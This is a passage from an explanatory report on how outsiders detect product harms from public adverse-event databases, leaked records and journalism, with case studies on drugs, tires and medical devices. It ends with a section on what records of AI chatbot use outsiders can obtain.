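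The rate of birth defects from thalidomide depended on when the mother took it. Lenz and Knapp put the dangerous period between the 27th and 40th days after conception, so a woman who took the drug only in the last months of pregnancy ran little risk of these defects. McBride's 34% rate averages women who took it during those two weeks with women who took it at other times in the first 16 weeks. Case reports on chatbot users also lack a denominator, and a psychiatrist usually can't find out how many other people used the same system, or for how long.

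## What can outsiders learn from public complaint databases?

The doctors who noticed damaged heart valves in fen-phen users found one another by phone. A public database collects such cases in one place, so an outsider can see when people report a harm unusually often for one product. But the reports can't show how often the product causes that harm.

### Who files the reports

The main public databases in the United States are the FDA's, for drugs and for medical devices, and NHTSA's, for vehicles.

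Most drug reports reach the FDA through manufacturers. A company must expedite a report if the harm is serious and not listed on the drug's label, according to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*.

Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, but doctors in their own practices can choose whether to report (Chen, 2026, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*). Vehicle complaints come mainly from owners, who write to NHTSA directly, though few did when the Firestone tires were failing.

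### What the FDA's 2026 merger changed

The FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026 to replace seven databases, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026). The FDA says those databases together took in about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. Reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food moved first, and the agency planned to add devices, human food and tobacco by the end of May.

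It is unclear whether the device reports moved on time. Chen wrote in June that they had, but in September the FDA still said it "is implementing" the system.

Outsiders can now search reports on several kinds of product on one dashboard, and the FDA publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. Faster publication helps most when a harm is new and rare. But a burst of reports after a news story also appears immediately, before anyone has checked them.

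The merger did not add data on how many people use each product. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, an opinion piece, also criticizes the FDA for launching the dashboard without a public comment period, leaving in duplicate reports, and making users do the standard statistical analysis themselves. Readers can also misread the reports. During the COVID-19 pandemic, anti-vaccine groups presented unverified death reports as proof that vaccines had killed thousands of people, and a 2022 survey found that only about one in four American adults understood that the reports did not prove this.

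Users must now accept a disclaimer before they see any data. *FDA AEMS*, by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends companies, suggests citing the disclaimer in court against plaintiffs' experts who rely on the reports. The disclaimer is a fair answer to an expert who derives a rate from the reports, but a weaker one to an expert who uses them only to show that a company had reason to investigate.

### Disproportionality analysis

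Since the reports come without a denominator, analysts compare them with other reports. They ask whether a harm makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of all other drugs' reports. This is called disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database holds these reports:

| | Liver injury | Any other harm |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 |

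The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 0.03 ÷ 0.005 = 6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = 5,970,000 ÷ 970,000 ≈ 6.2

The two are close because liver injury makes up a small share of all reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR is about 4.3 to 8.9, so chance is a poor explanation.

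The odds ratio in Graham's Vioxx study estimated a relative risk because his controls were people from the same health plan. In a complaint database, the "controls" are reports of other harms, which leave out people who took the drug and stayed well. The 30 liver injuries could have occurred among 10,000 users or 10 million, and the PRR would be 6 either way.

The number of actual liver injuries and the reports on other drugs are the same in every row of the next table. The rows differ only in the reporting on this drug or in its other side effects.

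| What happens | a | b | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 30 | 970 | 6.0 |
| A news story prompts 60 people to report older liver injuries | 90 | 970 | 17.0 |
| Patient and manufacturer both report each liver injury | 60 | 970 | 11.7 |
| Doctors blame the drug for only 5 of the 30 injuries | 5 | 970 | 1.0 |
| The drug also causes nausea, which adds 2,000 reports | 30 | 2,970 | 2.0 |

The fourth row resembles the reporting of heart attacks among Vioxx users. If 90% of reports were missing for every drug and every harm, the PRR would still be 6. It changes only when people report some harms or drugs more readily than others, as they did with bleeding among users of dabigatran when that blood thinner was new.

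Counting device reports can also understate the number of events, because one report may cover many. A study in *The BMJ* found 6,308 such summary reports, covering 159,503 events, between July 2019 and June 2025, according to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026). Manufacturers wrongly entered "1" as the number of events in 423 of them, so anyone adding up that field would miss 11,902 events. The FDA said in 2019 that it was ending an older program that kept many device reports from public view, but it continued to allow summary reports through unpublished exemptions, according to Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026).

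### Varenicline and the suicide reports

Pfizer's stop-smoking drug varenicline (Chantix) went on sale in the United States in 2006. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit, was tracking the FDA's reports on all drugs each quarter. By the last quarter of 2007, varenicline had more reports of serious harm than any other drug, according to In Vivo Blog (2008).

ISMP published its findings on 21 May 2008. It had reviewed 6,363 reports, including 3,063 of serious injuries and 78 of deaths, according to *Chantix blamed for 3,063 serious injuries and 78 deaths* (Polito, 2008), an article on a website that campaigns against the drug. ISMP advised doctors and patients to consider other ways to quit smoking. The same day, the Federal Aviation Administration barred pilots from taking the drug.

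Others had raised the alarm about varenicline (Chantix) before ISMP did. The FDA had said the previous autumn that it was reviewing reports of depression and suicidal behavior, and it had since issued a public warning (U.S. Pharmacist, *Advisory on Chantix*, 2008). The consumer group Public Citizen had advised against the drug in September 2007 (Wolfe, *New Study Highlights Dangers of Anti-Smoking Drug Chantix*, 2008). ISMP showed how varenicline compared with every other drug in the database.

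News coverage of varenicline's psychiatric effects could have prompted more reports and skewed the comparison, as In Vivo Blog pointed out. The drug's popularity would also have raised the count. Confounding was another problem, because quitting smoking can itself cause irritability and low mood, and smokers have a higher suicide rate than non-smokers. The FDA received 226 reports of suicide or self-injury in varenicline users in the first quarter of 2008, according to National PBM (2008), a notice from the pharmacy service of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The reports alone could not show how many of these people would have harmed themselves while quitting without the drug.

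The database was also missing cases. ISMP later found 150 completed suicides, some from 2007, that Pfizer had filed among hundreds of less serious reports in an appendix to a quarterly submission. As a result, FDA analysts had not known about more than half of the reported suicides in which varenicline was the main suspect, according to an ISMP passage in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Check Up* (2011). The FDA acknowledged that it could not evaluate the reports properly in that form. An outsider who charted these suicides by the date they reached the database would have seen a sudden increase years after some of the deaths.

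To settle the matter, the FDA required a randomized trial called EAGLES, paid for by Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of another quitting drug. In the trial, published in 2016, more than 8,000 smokers took varenicline, GlaxoSmithKline's drug, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks. Among smokers with no psychiatric history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had a moderate or severe psychiatric problem, compared with 2.4% on the placebo. Among those with a psychiatric disorder, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that chance could explain. Varenicline also helped more people quit than any of the alternatives. In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning it had added to varenicline's label in 2009.

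The trial is good evidence that varenicline doesn't often cause psychiatric problems, but much weaker evidence about suicide, which is too rare to study in this way. None of the roughly 2,000 people who took varenicline killed themselves, but that would be unsurprising even if the drug caused one suicide in every 1,000 users. If the drug caused few or no suicides, the alarm itself did harm by discouraging smokers from using a treatment that worked.

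### Aged tires

The public databases were almost no help with old tires. The early warning rules that followed the Firestone recall require tire makers to report claims only on tires less than five years old, and a tire can fail long after that.

Safety Research & Strategies, a consulting firm in Massachusetts, searched lawsuits for failures of old tires. Its *Comments on Tire Aging, Docket 2005-21276* (2006) lists 108 incidents, most of them crashes, in which the tread separated from a tire more than six years old. By June 2008, when the firm wrote to NHTSA, the list had grown to 159 incidents, with 128 deaths and 168 injuries. The firm's clients include lawyers, engineering firms, government and companies that sell safety products. Lawyers who sue tire makers gain if a regulator declares old tires dangerous, so the firm had a motive to find such cases. But the crashes are real, and a skeptic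 could check them against court records.

Nearly a third of the crashes on the 2006 list involved spare tires that had been used little or not at all. Such a tire looks new, and a driver can't easily tell its age. In 1970 the tire makers lobbied for a date code that ordinary buyers couldn't read, and Firestone argued that showing the age plainly would introduce "a totally artificial measure of quality". Until 2000, the code regulators chose gave the week and only the last digit of the year, so "311" could mean the 31st week of 1971, 1981 or 1991. In 2006 a 17-year-old in Florida died when a tire came apart on the Ford Explorer her father had recently bought her. The vehicle had four matching tires, three from 2001 and one from 1994, and the 1994 tire failed.

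A failure rate can't be calculated from a list of crashes alone. In November 2007 the tire makers' trade association submitted an analysis of claims in which the claim rate rose until tires were about six years old and then fell. The association warned against concluding that a 15-year-old tire was about as safe as a one-year-old one, because people tend to drive less on very old tires. Safety Research & Strategies objected that the analysis gave no underlying counts and pooled all the manufacturers' claims. The analysis also estimated the number of old tires in use from tires on their way to scrap processors.

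Insurance claims offered a better test. In August 2007 NHTSA reported to Congress on one set of claims from 2002 to 2006. Hot states accounted for 77% of the claims, and 84% of the hot-state claims involved tires more than six years old. If a fifth of the tires in those states were that old, they produced claims at about 21 times the rate of newer tires. Even if half were, the rate was about five times as high. Claims handlers may have been quicker to blame a tire they knew was old, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

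The firm had been pressing NHTSA to act since 2003, and in 2008 it was still asking for a simple warning to consumers. By then nearly all car makers advised replacing tires after six years, but they put the advice deep in the owner's manual.

### Rosiglitazone and the trials GSK had to post

Randomized trials provide the fair comparison group that complaints and lawsuits lack, but the company that ran them usually holds the results. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, accusing it of concealing trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The company settled by agreeing to post summaries of its trials online. The summaries also covered other drugs, including GSK's type 2 diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia).

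Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and Kathy Wolski, a statistician there, studied whether rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attacks. *Effect of rosiglitazone on the risk of myocardial infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined GSK's summaries with published papers and documents on the FDA's website. Of 116 possible trials, 42 met their criteria, according to touchENDOCRINOLOGY's *The Blow Up*. The trials had to last more than 24 weeks and include a control group that did not take the drug. The 42 trials had 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 12,283 controls.

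There were 86 heart attacks among the patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among the controls (0.59%). These totals misleadingly make the drug look harmless because 41 of the controls' 72 heart attacks came from ADOPT, a long trial with two control groups and only one rosiglitazone group. Within ADOPT, 1.85% of the patients on rosiglitazone had a heart attack, compared with 1.42% of the controls.

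Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only within each trial, using a technique called the Peto method:

ln(odds ratio) = Σ(O − E) ÷ ΣV

For each trial, *O* is the number of heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group, and *E* is the number expected if the drug made no difference. *V* is the variance, which measures how much *O* would vary around *E* by chance. ADOPT had 68 heart attacks among 4,351 patients, about a third of them on rosiglitazone, so *E* was 22.8. *O* was 27 and *V* was 14.9, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.33. Adding up the figures for all the trials gave an odds ratio of 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). For death from cardiovascular causes, the odds ratio was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74).

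The lower limit of 1.03 left little room for error, and critics found several possible sources of it. Nissen and Wolski had no data on individual patients, so they couldn't account for when each heart attack happened. Timing matters because a higher share of controls than of rosiglitazone patients dropped out in 66% of a later, larger set of 54 trials, according to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*. If researchers stopped following dropouts, the rosiglitazone patients had more time in which a heart attack could be recorded.

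Heart attacks were also rare in most of the trials. In 15 of those 54, nobody in any group had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. Such trials add zero to both sums in the Peto formula, so they don't affect the result, although a critic might count them as weak evidence of safety. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warned that with so few events the result can depend heavily on the method. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review, notes that the increase in heart attacks was not statistically significant under some other methods, though every analysis pointed towards harm.

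Another 2007 analysis avoided part of the problem by pooling only four trials, with 14,291 patients. It found a relative risk of 1.42 for heart attack and 2.09 for heart failure, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of the drug class. GSK had pooled 42 trials and told the FDA in 2006 that heart problems caused by poor blood flow were about 30% more common with rosiglitazone. The company had therefore found the risk before Nissen and Wolski published, but their analysis forced people to pay attention to it. In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk of these heart problems, though nearly all of them wanted to keep it on the market.

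Much of the later evidence came from RECORD, a GSK trial that the European regulator had requested in 2000. It compared rosiglitazone with standard treatment in 4,447 patients. The final results, in 2009, showed no significant increase in heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, which could have affected what they reported, so the FDA had researchers at Duke University re-examine the records. They reached the same conclusion, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

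RECORD did not refute Nissen and Wolski, however. It estimated a relative risk of 1.14 for heart attacks, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63, which includes their figure of 1.43. It also confirmed that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart failure. In 2010 Europe took rosiglitazone off the market and the FDA severely restricted it, but the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after the Duke review. Since December 2008 the FDA had already expected the makers of new diabetes drugs to show in trials that their products did not substantially raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

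## What have journalists uncovered from official records?

Nissen and Wolski found much of their evidence on rosiglitazone in summaries that GSK had to post online. Journalists have often had to rely on unpublished records that reluctant regulators released or insiders leaked.

Reporters often obtain records that an agency has withheld, or combine records that no agency has combined. They also find people who were hurt and make it harder for officials to do nothing, as the Houston station KHOU did with the Firestone tires. They seldom discover a harm that no doctor or engineer had suspected.

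### How a records request works

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency may withhold some kinds of information, including trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which can cover much of what a manufacturer tells its regulator. If the agency refuses a request, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue.

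Delays can hinder reporters as much as refusals. In September 2018 reporters at Kaiser Health News, now KFF Health News, began requesting records on several medical devices. Officials estimated that one request would take 22 months and refused to speed up others because they saw no "compelling need". ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette sued the FDA in April 2023 over its slow release of records on Philips breathing machines. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *How we investigated the Philips CPAP recall* (2023), the case was still open when the two newsrooms' first stories came out that September, so the reporters relied on leaked e-mails, unsealed court papers and the FDA's public database.

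Other governments release less. *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide As Governments Fail On Safety*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reported that European Union regulators refused to publish their reports of device injuries. They said that publishing them would reveal confidential commercial information and scare the public unnecessarily.

### Rezulin

Warner-Lambert's diabetes drug Rezulin went on sale in the United States in 1997. The first FDA doctor to review it, John Gueriguian, had recommended against approval, partly because it might harm the liver. The agency took him off the review after the company complained about his language, and its advisory committee never saw what he had written. Rezulin left the British market in December 1997, after the first cases of liver failure. The FDA kept it on sale but changed the label four times, mostly to have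 doctors test patients' livers more often.

David Willman of the Los Angeles Times began reporting on Rezulin in 1998. On 4 December the FDA told the paper that it had linked at least 33 deaths to the drug, according to the newspaper's timeline, *Rezulin*. Willman then reported an FDA doctor's estimate, which the agency had not disclosed, that more than 12,000 users would suffer some liver injury and 2,000 of them could die, according to California Healthline's *REZULIN*. Willman (2000) later described a warning from November 1997 that up to 2,000 patients could suffer serious liver injury unless doctors monitored them closely. These are probably versions of the same estimate, but the first gives 2,000 as possible deaths and the second as possible serious injuries.

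Early in 2000 Willman obtained e-mails from inside the FDA. Robert Misbin, a medical officer who had supported approving Rezulin, now wanted it withdrawn. Another e-mail cited a "conservative estimate" that 35 of the 70,000 patients who had started Rezulin since the previous July would suffer liver failure. This rate, one in 2,000, was more useful than any count of deaths because it accounted for how many patients had started the drug.

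Warner-Lambert maintained that the drug was safe if doctors used it as recommended. The company pointed out that there were no reported deaths from liver failure among patients who had started the drug in recent months. This was weak reassurance because David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who later studied Vioxx, had found that the risk grew the longer patients took it. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, said she had wanted to see first whether two newer drugs, including rosiglitazone, were easier on the liver.

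The FDA announced the withdrawal on 21 March 2000, eleven days after Willman reported that five of its doctors were worried about further delay. The doctors might have prevailed without him, since the newer drugs gave patients an alternative, but Misbin, at least, thought outside pressure was necessary. He wrote to a senator on 3 March that without the threat of a congressional hearing he saw "little hope of turning this around until many more patients have died". FDA staff and British doctors already knew about the harm. Willman found that senior officials had overruled or kept quiet about the warnings.

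His stories also show how far a count of reports can drift from a count of cases that somebody has reviewed.

| | Liver failures the FDA linked to Rezulin | Deaths among them | All deaths for which reports named Rezulin as a suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | 43 | 28 | |
| February 2000 | 85 | 58 | |
| Withdrawal, March 2000 | 91 | 63 | 391 (reports to 30 June) |
| Later Times count | 94 | 66 | 556 |

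The last row comes from California Healthline's *Warner-Lambert Officials Failed To Inform FDA About Rezulin’s Potential Side Effects*. After the withdrawal, the FDA's count of liver-failure deaths rose by three, while the number of reported deaths, which included deaths from any cause, rose by 165. Patients had stopped taking the drug, so most of the increase probably came from late reports, some of them prompted by publicity or by lawsuits from about 5,100 users or their survivors. The later count may also have used a looser definition. Heart disease is common among people with diabetes, so the reports couldn't show whether Rezulin had also caused fatal heart problems, and the company never completed a heart study that the FDA had requested.

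In December 2000 Willman widened the investigation to seven drugs that the FDA had approved since 1993 and that later left the market. The paper searched every report on them, by hand and by computer, and counted 1,002 deaths. It included a death only if the person reporting it had named the drug as the leading suspect, and a former FDA epidemiologist reviewed the method. Rezulin and Propulsid, a heartburn drug, accounted for 693 of the deaths.

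Willman argued that the agency had become too eager to approve drugs, and the dissenting reviews he found support him. The number of withdrawals is weaker evidence, because the FDA approved 42% more new compounds from 1993 to 1999 than in the seven years before, and more approvals would lead to more withdrawals even if reviewers were just as careful. Woodcock replied that all drugs have risks and that withdrawing some of these drugs had been a loss to patients. The FDA did admit "possible missteps" over Rezulin, according to California Healthline's *FDA Acknowledges ‘Possible Missteps’ in Handling Rezulin*.

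### The FDA's separate channel for device reports

Douglas Kwazneski was helping a surgeon in Pittsburgh remove an appendix when the surgical stapler, which cuts tissue and seals it, locked up. He searched the FDA's public database of device reports and found no similar malfunctions. But when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

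KFF Health News published the explanation in March 2019, in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. Since 2000, the FDA had allowed some manufacturers to leave injuries and malfunctions out of its public database and send the agency periodic spreadsheets instead. The reporters noticed indirect references to these exemptions in public records, and the agency confirmed the exemptions after months of questions. Manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. Robert Califf, who had run the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the practice.

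According to KFF Health News, the stapler maker Covidien, which Medtronic owns, reported 84 injuries or malfunctions publicly in 2016 and nearly 10,000 through the separate channel. Ethicon, the other big stapler maker, said it had not used the exemptions. If so, a surgeon comparing the two companies in the public database would have seen all of Ethicon's reported problems and almost none of Covidien's. Christine Posin, a former manager at a device company, said sales representatives could print out the public reports and use them to persuade a doctor to switch.

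The FDA had a reasonable motive for the spreadsheets. Larry Kessler, a former official who helped create the program, said about 15 people had been reading thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. A spreadsheet made it easier to spot a sudden increase. The agency said the program was for well-known problems and that it had revoked most of the exemptions in 2017. But none of this required secrecy, and the first list of exempt devices was public. Kessler was surprised that later ones weren't.

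Medtronic said that it complied with the FDA's requirements, and Covidien later told a court that the agency had invited it to file this way. So in this case the manufacturers had given the FDA the reports, and the FDA had kept them from the public. Kwazneski and other surgeons already knew that staplers failed, but the reporters discovered why the public record didn't show those failures.

They also found exemptions for other devices. Makers of pelvic mesh could file a single public report for a batch of injuries that patients had alleged in lawsuits, and one such report covered 1,175 people. Edwards Lifesciences had used summaries of registry data to report more than 1,800 deaths among patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve. The company said this prevented duplicate reports, which is a fair point, and many of these patients were probably old and ill enough to have died anyway. But a doctor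 who wanted to check had to request the details and could wait up to two years for them.

Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, called for the release of all the data, and in June 2019 the agency published 5.7 million reports. In 2021 it tightened its oversight of surgical staplers. But Kenner found that it kept granting other exemptions without publishing them.

Like the FDA's other reports, these don't show how many devices were used. The end of the exemption also created a false trend. Medtronic reported about 1,000 problems with its staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, and someone who didn't know about the change might have concluded that the staples had become eleven times as dangerous.

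### The Implant Files

ICIJ published its investigation of medical devices in November 2018, four months before the story on hidden reports. Reporting by Jet Schouten, a Dutch broadcast journalist, inspired the investigation. According to ICIJ's *About The Implant Files Investigation*, more than 250 journalists in 36 countries took part and made over 1,500 requests for government records.

No one had a worldwide list of device recalls, so ICIJ built one from more than 70,000 recalls and safety notices in 11 countries, matching devices sold under different names. The comparison showed that warnings issued in one country often didn't reach others. In 2015 and 2016 the manufacturer Biomet sent safety alerts about one of its metal-on-metal hips to surgeons in Australia, Britain and several other countries, but not to those in Canada or the United States. Connie Hill, a patient in Arizona, said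 she "never heard a damn thing about it". The FDA replied that it had posted a general notice about metal-on-metal hips in 2011.

The most widely quoted result was that, over ten years, reports to the FDA had linked devices to more than 1.7 million injuries and nearly 83,000 deaths. The FDA objects that such reports alone can't show that a device caused a death, and one of ICIJ's own examples shows how much this matters. About 268,000 people received Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart. In July 2007 a Minnesota cardiologist published a study showing that it failed more often than expected. Medtronic recalled it in October, citing five deaths that broken wires may have caused. In 2009 the company raised that figure to 13, while ICIJ found reports linking the wire to 2,000 deaths.

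People with defibrillators have serious heart disease, and some of the 2,000 would have died even if their wires had worked. Medtronic also had reason to attribute as few deaths as possible to its product. A French study that followed nearly 1,000 patients found that more than a fifth of their wires had fractured after five years. This is better evidence of the danger, but it doesn't show how many deaths the wires caused.

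ICIJ also used a machine-learning program to search the reports for deaths that companies had filed as injuries or malfunctions, and found 2,100. These would add only about 2.5% to the 83,000. But Madris Tomes, a former FDA data specialist, said that the agency might never read a death report filed as a malfunction. ICIJ's main article says that a device may have caused or contributed to 220 of the 2,100 deaths. Its summary page says the 220 "could be directly linked" to device failure, which is a stronger claim than the reports support.

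ICIJ counted nearly 8,500 reports of women who needed Bayer's contraceptive implant Essure removed. Bayer replied that lawsuits and publicity had distorted the device's record, and that women suing the company had generated many of the reports on it. The lawsuits could well have inflated the number of reports, but that doesn't show that the removals didn't happen. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, argued that more human trials of implants would not prevent all future harm.

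Most of the harms in the Implant Files were already known, often from surgeons or registries, and the journalists spread those findings to countries where patients hadn't heard of them. The journalists themselves discovered the uneven warnings and the misfiled deaths. As the stories appeared, the FDA moved to reform its main fast route for clearing devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *International investigation links 1.7M injuries to medical devices*. The agency knew the stories were coming because it had answered ICIJ's questions at length, but it may already have been planning the change.

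### Philips's late complaints

Philips put foam in its ventilators and its machines for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, to make them quieter. In June 2021 it recalled millions of them because the foam could crumble and send particles and chemicals into users' airways. Two years after the recall made the hazard public, an investigation by ProPublica and the Post-Gazette found that Philips had received complaints for 11 years and kept most of them from the FDA.

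Each report in the public database gives the date the company received the complaint. Reporters pulled more than 100,000 reports about the recalled machines and compared that date with the filing date. Philips had missed the usual 30-day deadline for more than 3,700 complaints about the foam, including over 2,500 that it had held for more than two years. The earliest complaint dated from 2010. Philips submitted the old complaints only after the recall, but from then on anyone could have made this comparison. Everhart and colleagues later made it for all device makers.

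Philips said it had evaluated the complaints case by case and decided it didn't need to report them, then submitted them "out of an abundance of caution". The FDA told the reporters the company should have submitted many of them. Philips also said it learned of the problem's possible significance only in early 2021. Its own records cast doubt on this. In 2015 it learned of crumbling foam in ventilators in Japan and repaired those machines, and in April 2018 one of its engineers wrote to the foam supplier about "a potential safety concern". In two internal evaluations that began in late 2020, the company called the risk "UNACCEPTABLE".

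The reporters had much less evidence that the foam made people ill. After the recall, users and others reported nearly 2,000 cancers, 600 liver and kidney illnesses and 17,000 respiratory problems. But if 5 million people had used the machines, and one in 200 would have developed cancer each year without them, there would have been 25,000 cancers a year anyway, so 2,000 reports are almost no evidence about whether the foam causes cancer. Reports of particles in the mask are much better evidence that the foam was crumbling, because a machine is unlikely to produce them otherwise.

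Studies in France and Canada found no higher cancer risk among users of Philips machines than among users of other brands. The Canadian researchers didn't know whether patients used their machines regularly, which could have hidden a real effect, and the French researchers said they needed more time and more patients. Laboratory tests of the foam were positive for genotoxicity, the ability to damage genes, which can lead to cancer. Philips cites an outside assessment that the machines are still unlikely to cause harm, but three experts the reporters consulted disagreed.

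Philips later agreed with the Justice Department to stop selling sleep apnea machines in the United States and to adopt new safeguards. ProPublica's *With Every Breath* lists both among the effects of its reporting, but federal prosecutors had subpoenaed the company the year before the stories ran and would probably have acted anyway. MM+M reported a proposed settlement of about $1 billion with injured users, but it grew out of lawsuits that followed the recall.

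The reporting is more clearly linked to action in Congress. Senators cited the series when they asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FDA handles recalls. The FDA had received hundreds of complaints about the machines over the years and never ordered a recall. GAO (2025) found that manufacturers recalled 3,934 devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all voluntarily.

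## What can outsiders see of how AI systems are used?

Reporters exposed Philips's late filings by comparing two dates in a public database. Regulators publish nothing comparable for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT. The European Union, California and, from 2027, New York require some AI developers to report serious incidents but don't require anyone to publish the reports, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders also need records of ordinary use to calculate how often incidents occur, and those records are scattered among several holders.

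### Who holds the records

An AI model's developer has the fullest record of how it is used. The developer's usage logs store what people asked and what the system answered or did, and its accounts link those logs to a person or organization. But its usage studies may leave out some traffic. Businesses can reach Anthropic's Claude models directly or through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic's studies cover only direct access, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*.

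A deployer, which builds a product such as a customer-service chatbot on a model, can keep the conversations in that product. Cloud services and routing services, which pass requests on to many companies' models, can see which model answered and when, but often not who asked. Users have the histories of their own conversations.

Nobody has a combined record of how open-weight models are used, since people can download them and run them on their own machines. For deepfake software, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the number of copies in use from GitHub stars, which people use to bookmark projects on the code-sharing site. A star shows interest in the software but is poor evidence that anybody used it.

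### What developers publish

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Most of the team worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, software sorted a sample of about 1.1 million conversations by topic, and no researcher saw a message. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million, perhaps because the study used more than one sample.

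OpenAI now updates similar figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but only from individual plans, so it omits business accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender and guesses it from first names. Anyone may reuse the figures (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *Download data and methodology*, 2026), but they are aggregates, such as each topic's share of messages. Outsiders can't use them to check whether people who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day fare worse than people who seldom use it.

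A developer can come closer to answering that question by surveying its users and linking their answers to their logs. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) did this for about 9,700 Claude users, using up to 20 randomly chosen sessions from each. The questions were about work, not health, and the respondents were far from typical. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

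For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers surveyed users through a pop-up, ran classifiers on the conversations of the heaviest users of a voice feature, and matched the results to survey answers by user identifier. Like Kaiser's records in the Vioxx study, the matched data showed exposure and outcome for the same person. Outsiders can match such data only for the few people who share their chat histories, and the developer decides whether to publish what it finds. Microsoft's researchers also used proprietary company data for *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

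### What outsiders can collect

Surveys can include people who don't use AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from December 2025 in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. In another, from October 2025, 35% of Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. A third, from spring 2025, found that 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, systems designed for conversations that feel personal. But people may underreport their use out of embarrassment, as *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) points out, and few could say which model had answered them.

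That study used browsing records from Comscore, a market-research company that tracks which websites a panel of American households visits, so researchers can compare a household's behavior before and after it starts using a chatbot. The panel covers desktop browsing, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), so it misses phone apps, and web addresses don't show what anyone told the chatbot. Members of the panel in *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) agreed to share their conversations as well as their browsing. But the panel company controls those data, and the researchers withheld the sample size, so readers can't judge how precise the results are.

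Users can also donate their histories. Under European data protection law, people can demand a copy of the data a platform holds about them. ChatGPT's export gives the text and time of each message and the model that answered, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), so it identifies the product much as the code on a pharmacy claim does. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses histories from 300 people with at least 90 days of use and 100 conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited on a crowdsourcing site. These donors don't represent the population of any of the four countries, according to *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the same donors.

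A much larger public collection, WildChat-4.8M, has conversations from 2,641,054 users, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe these as single sessions from anonymous people. Their own data cover several years of a person's life, which makes the data more useful for studying harm but increases the privacy risk, because the events people describe can identify them even without a name. The researchers therefore won't publish the conversations, and other academics must apply for access to part of them.

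Donors also differ from people who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 users of the companion app Character.AI who donated their chat logs with survey participants who didn't. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, and so were people who used the app more intensively, which complicates using the logs to study whether heavy use makes people unhappy. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but could correct only for traits their survey had measured.

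Fewer people agree to each further request for data. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants donated a ChatGPT history. The researchers asked those 767 for a second donation that they could link to records from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and 425 people, 15% of the original group, gave one.

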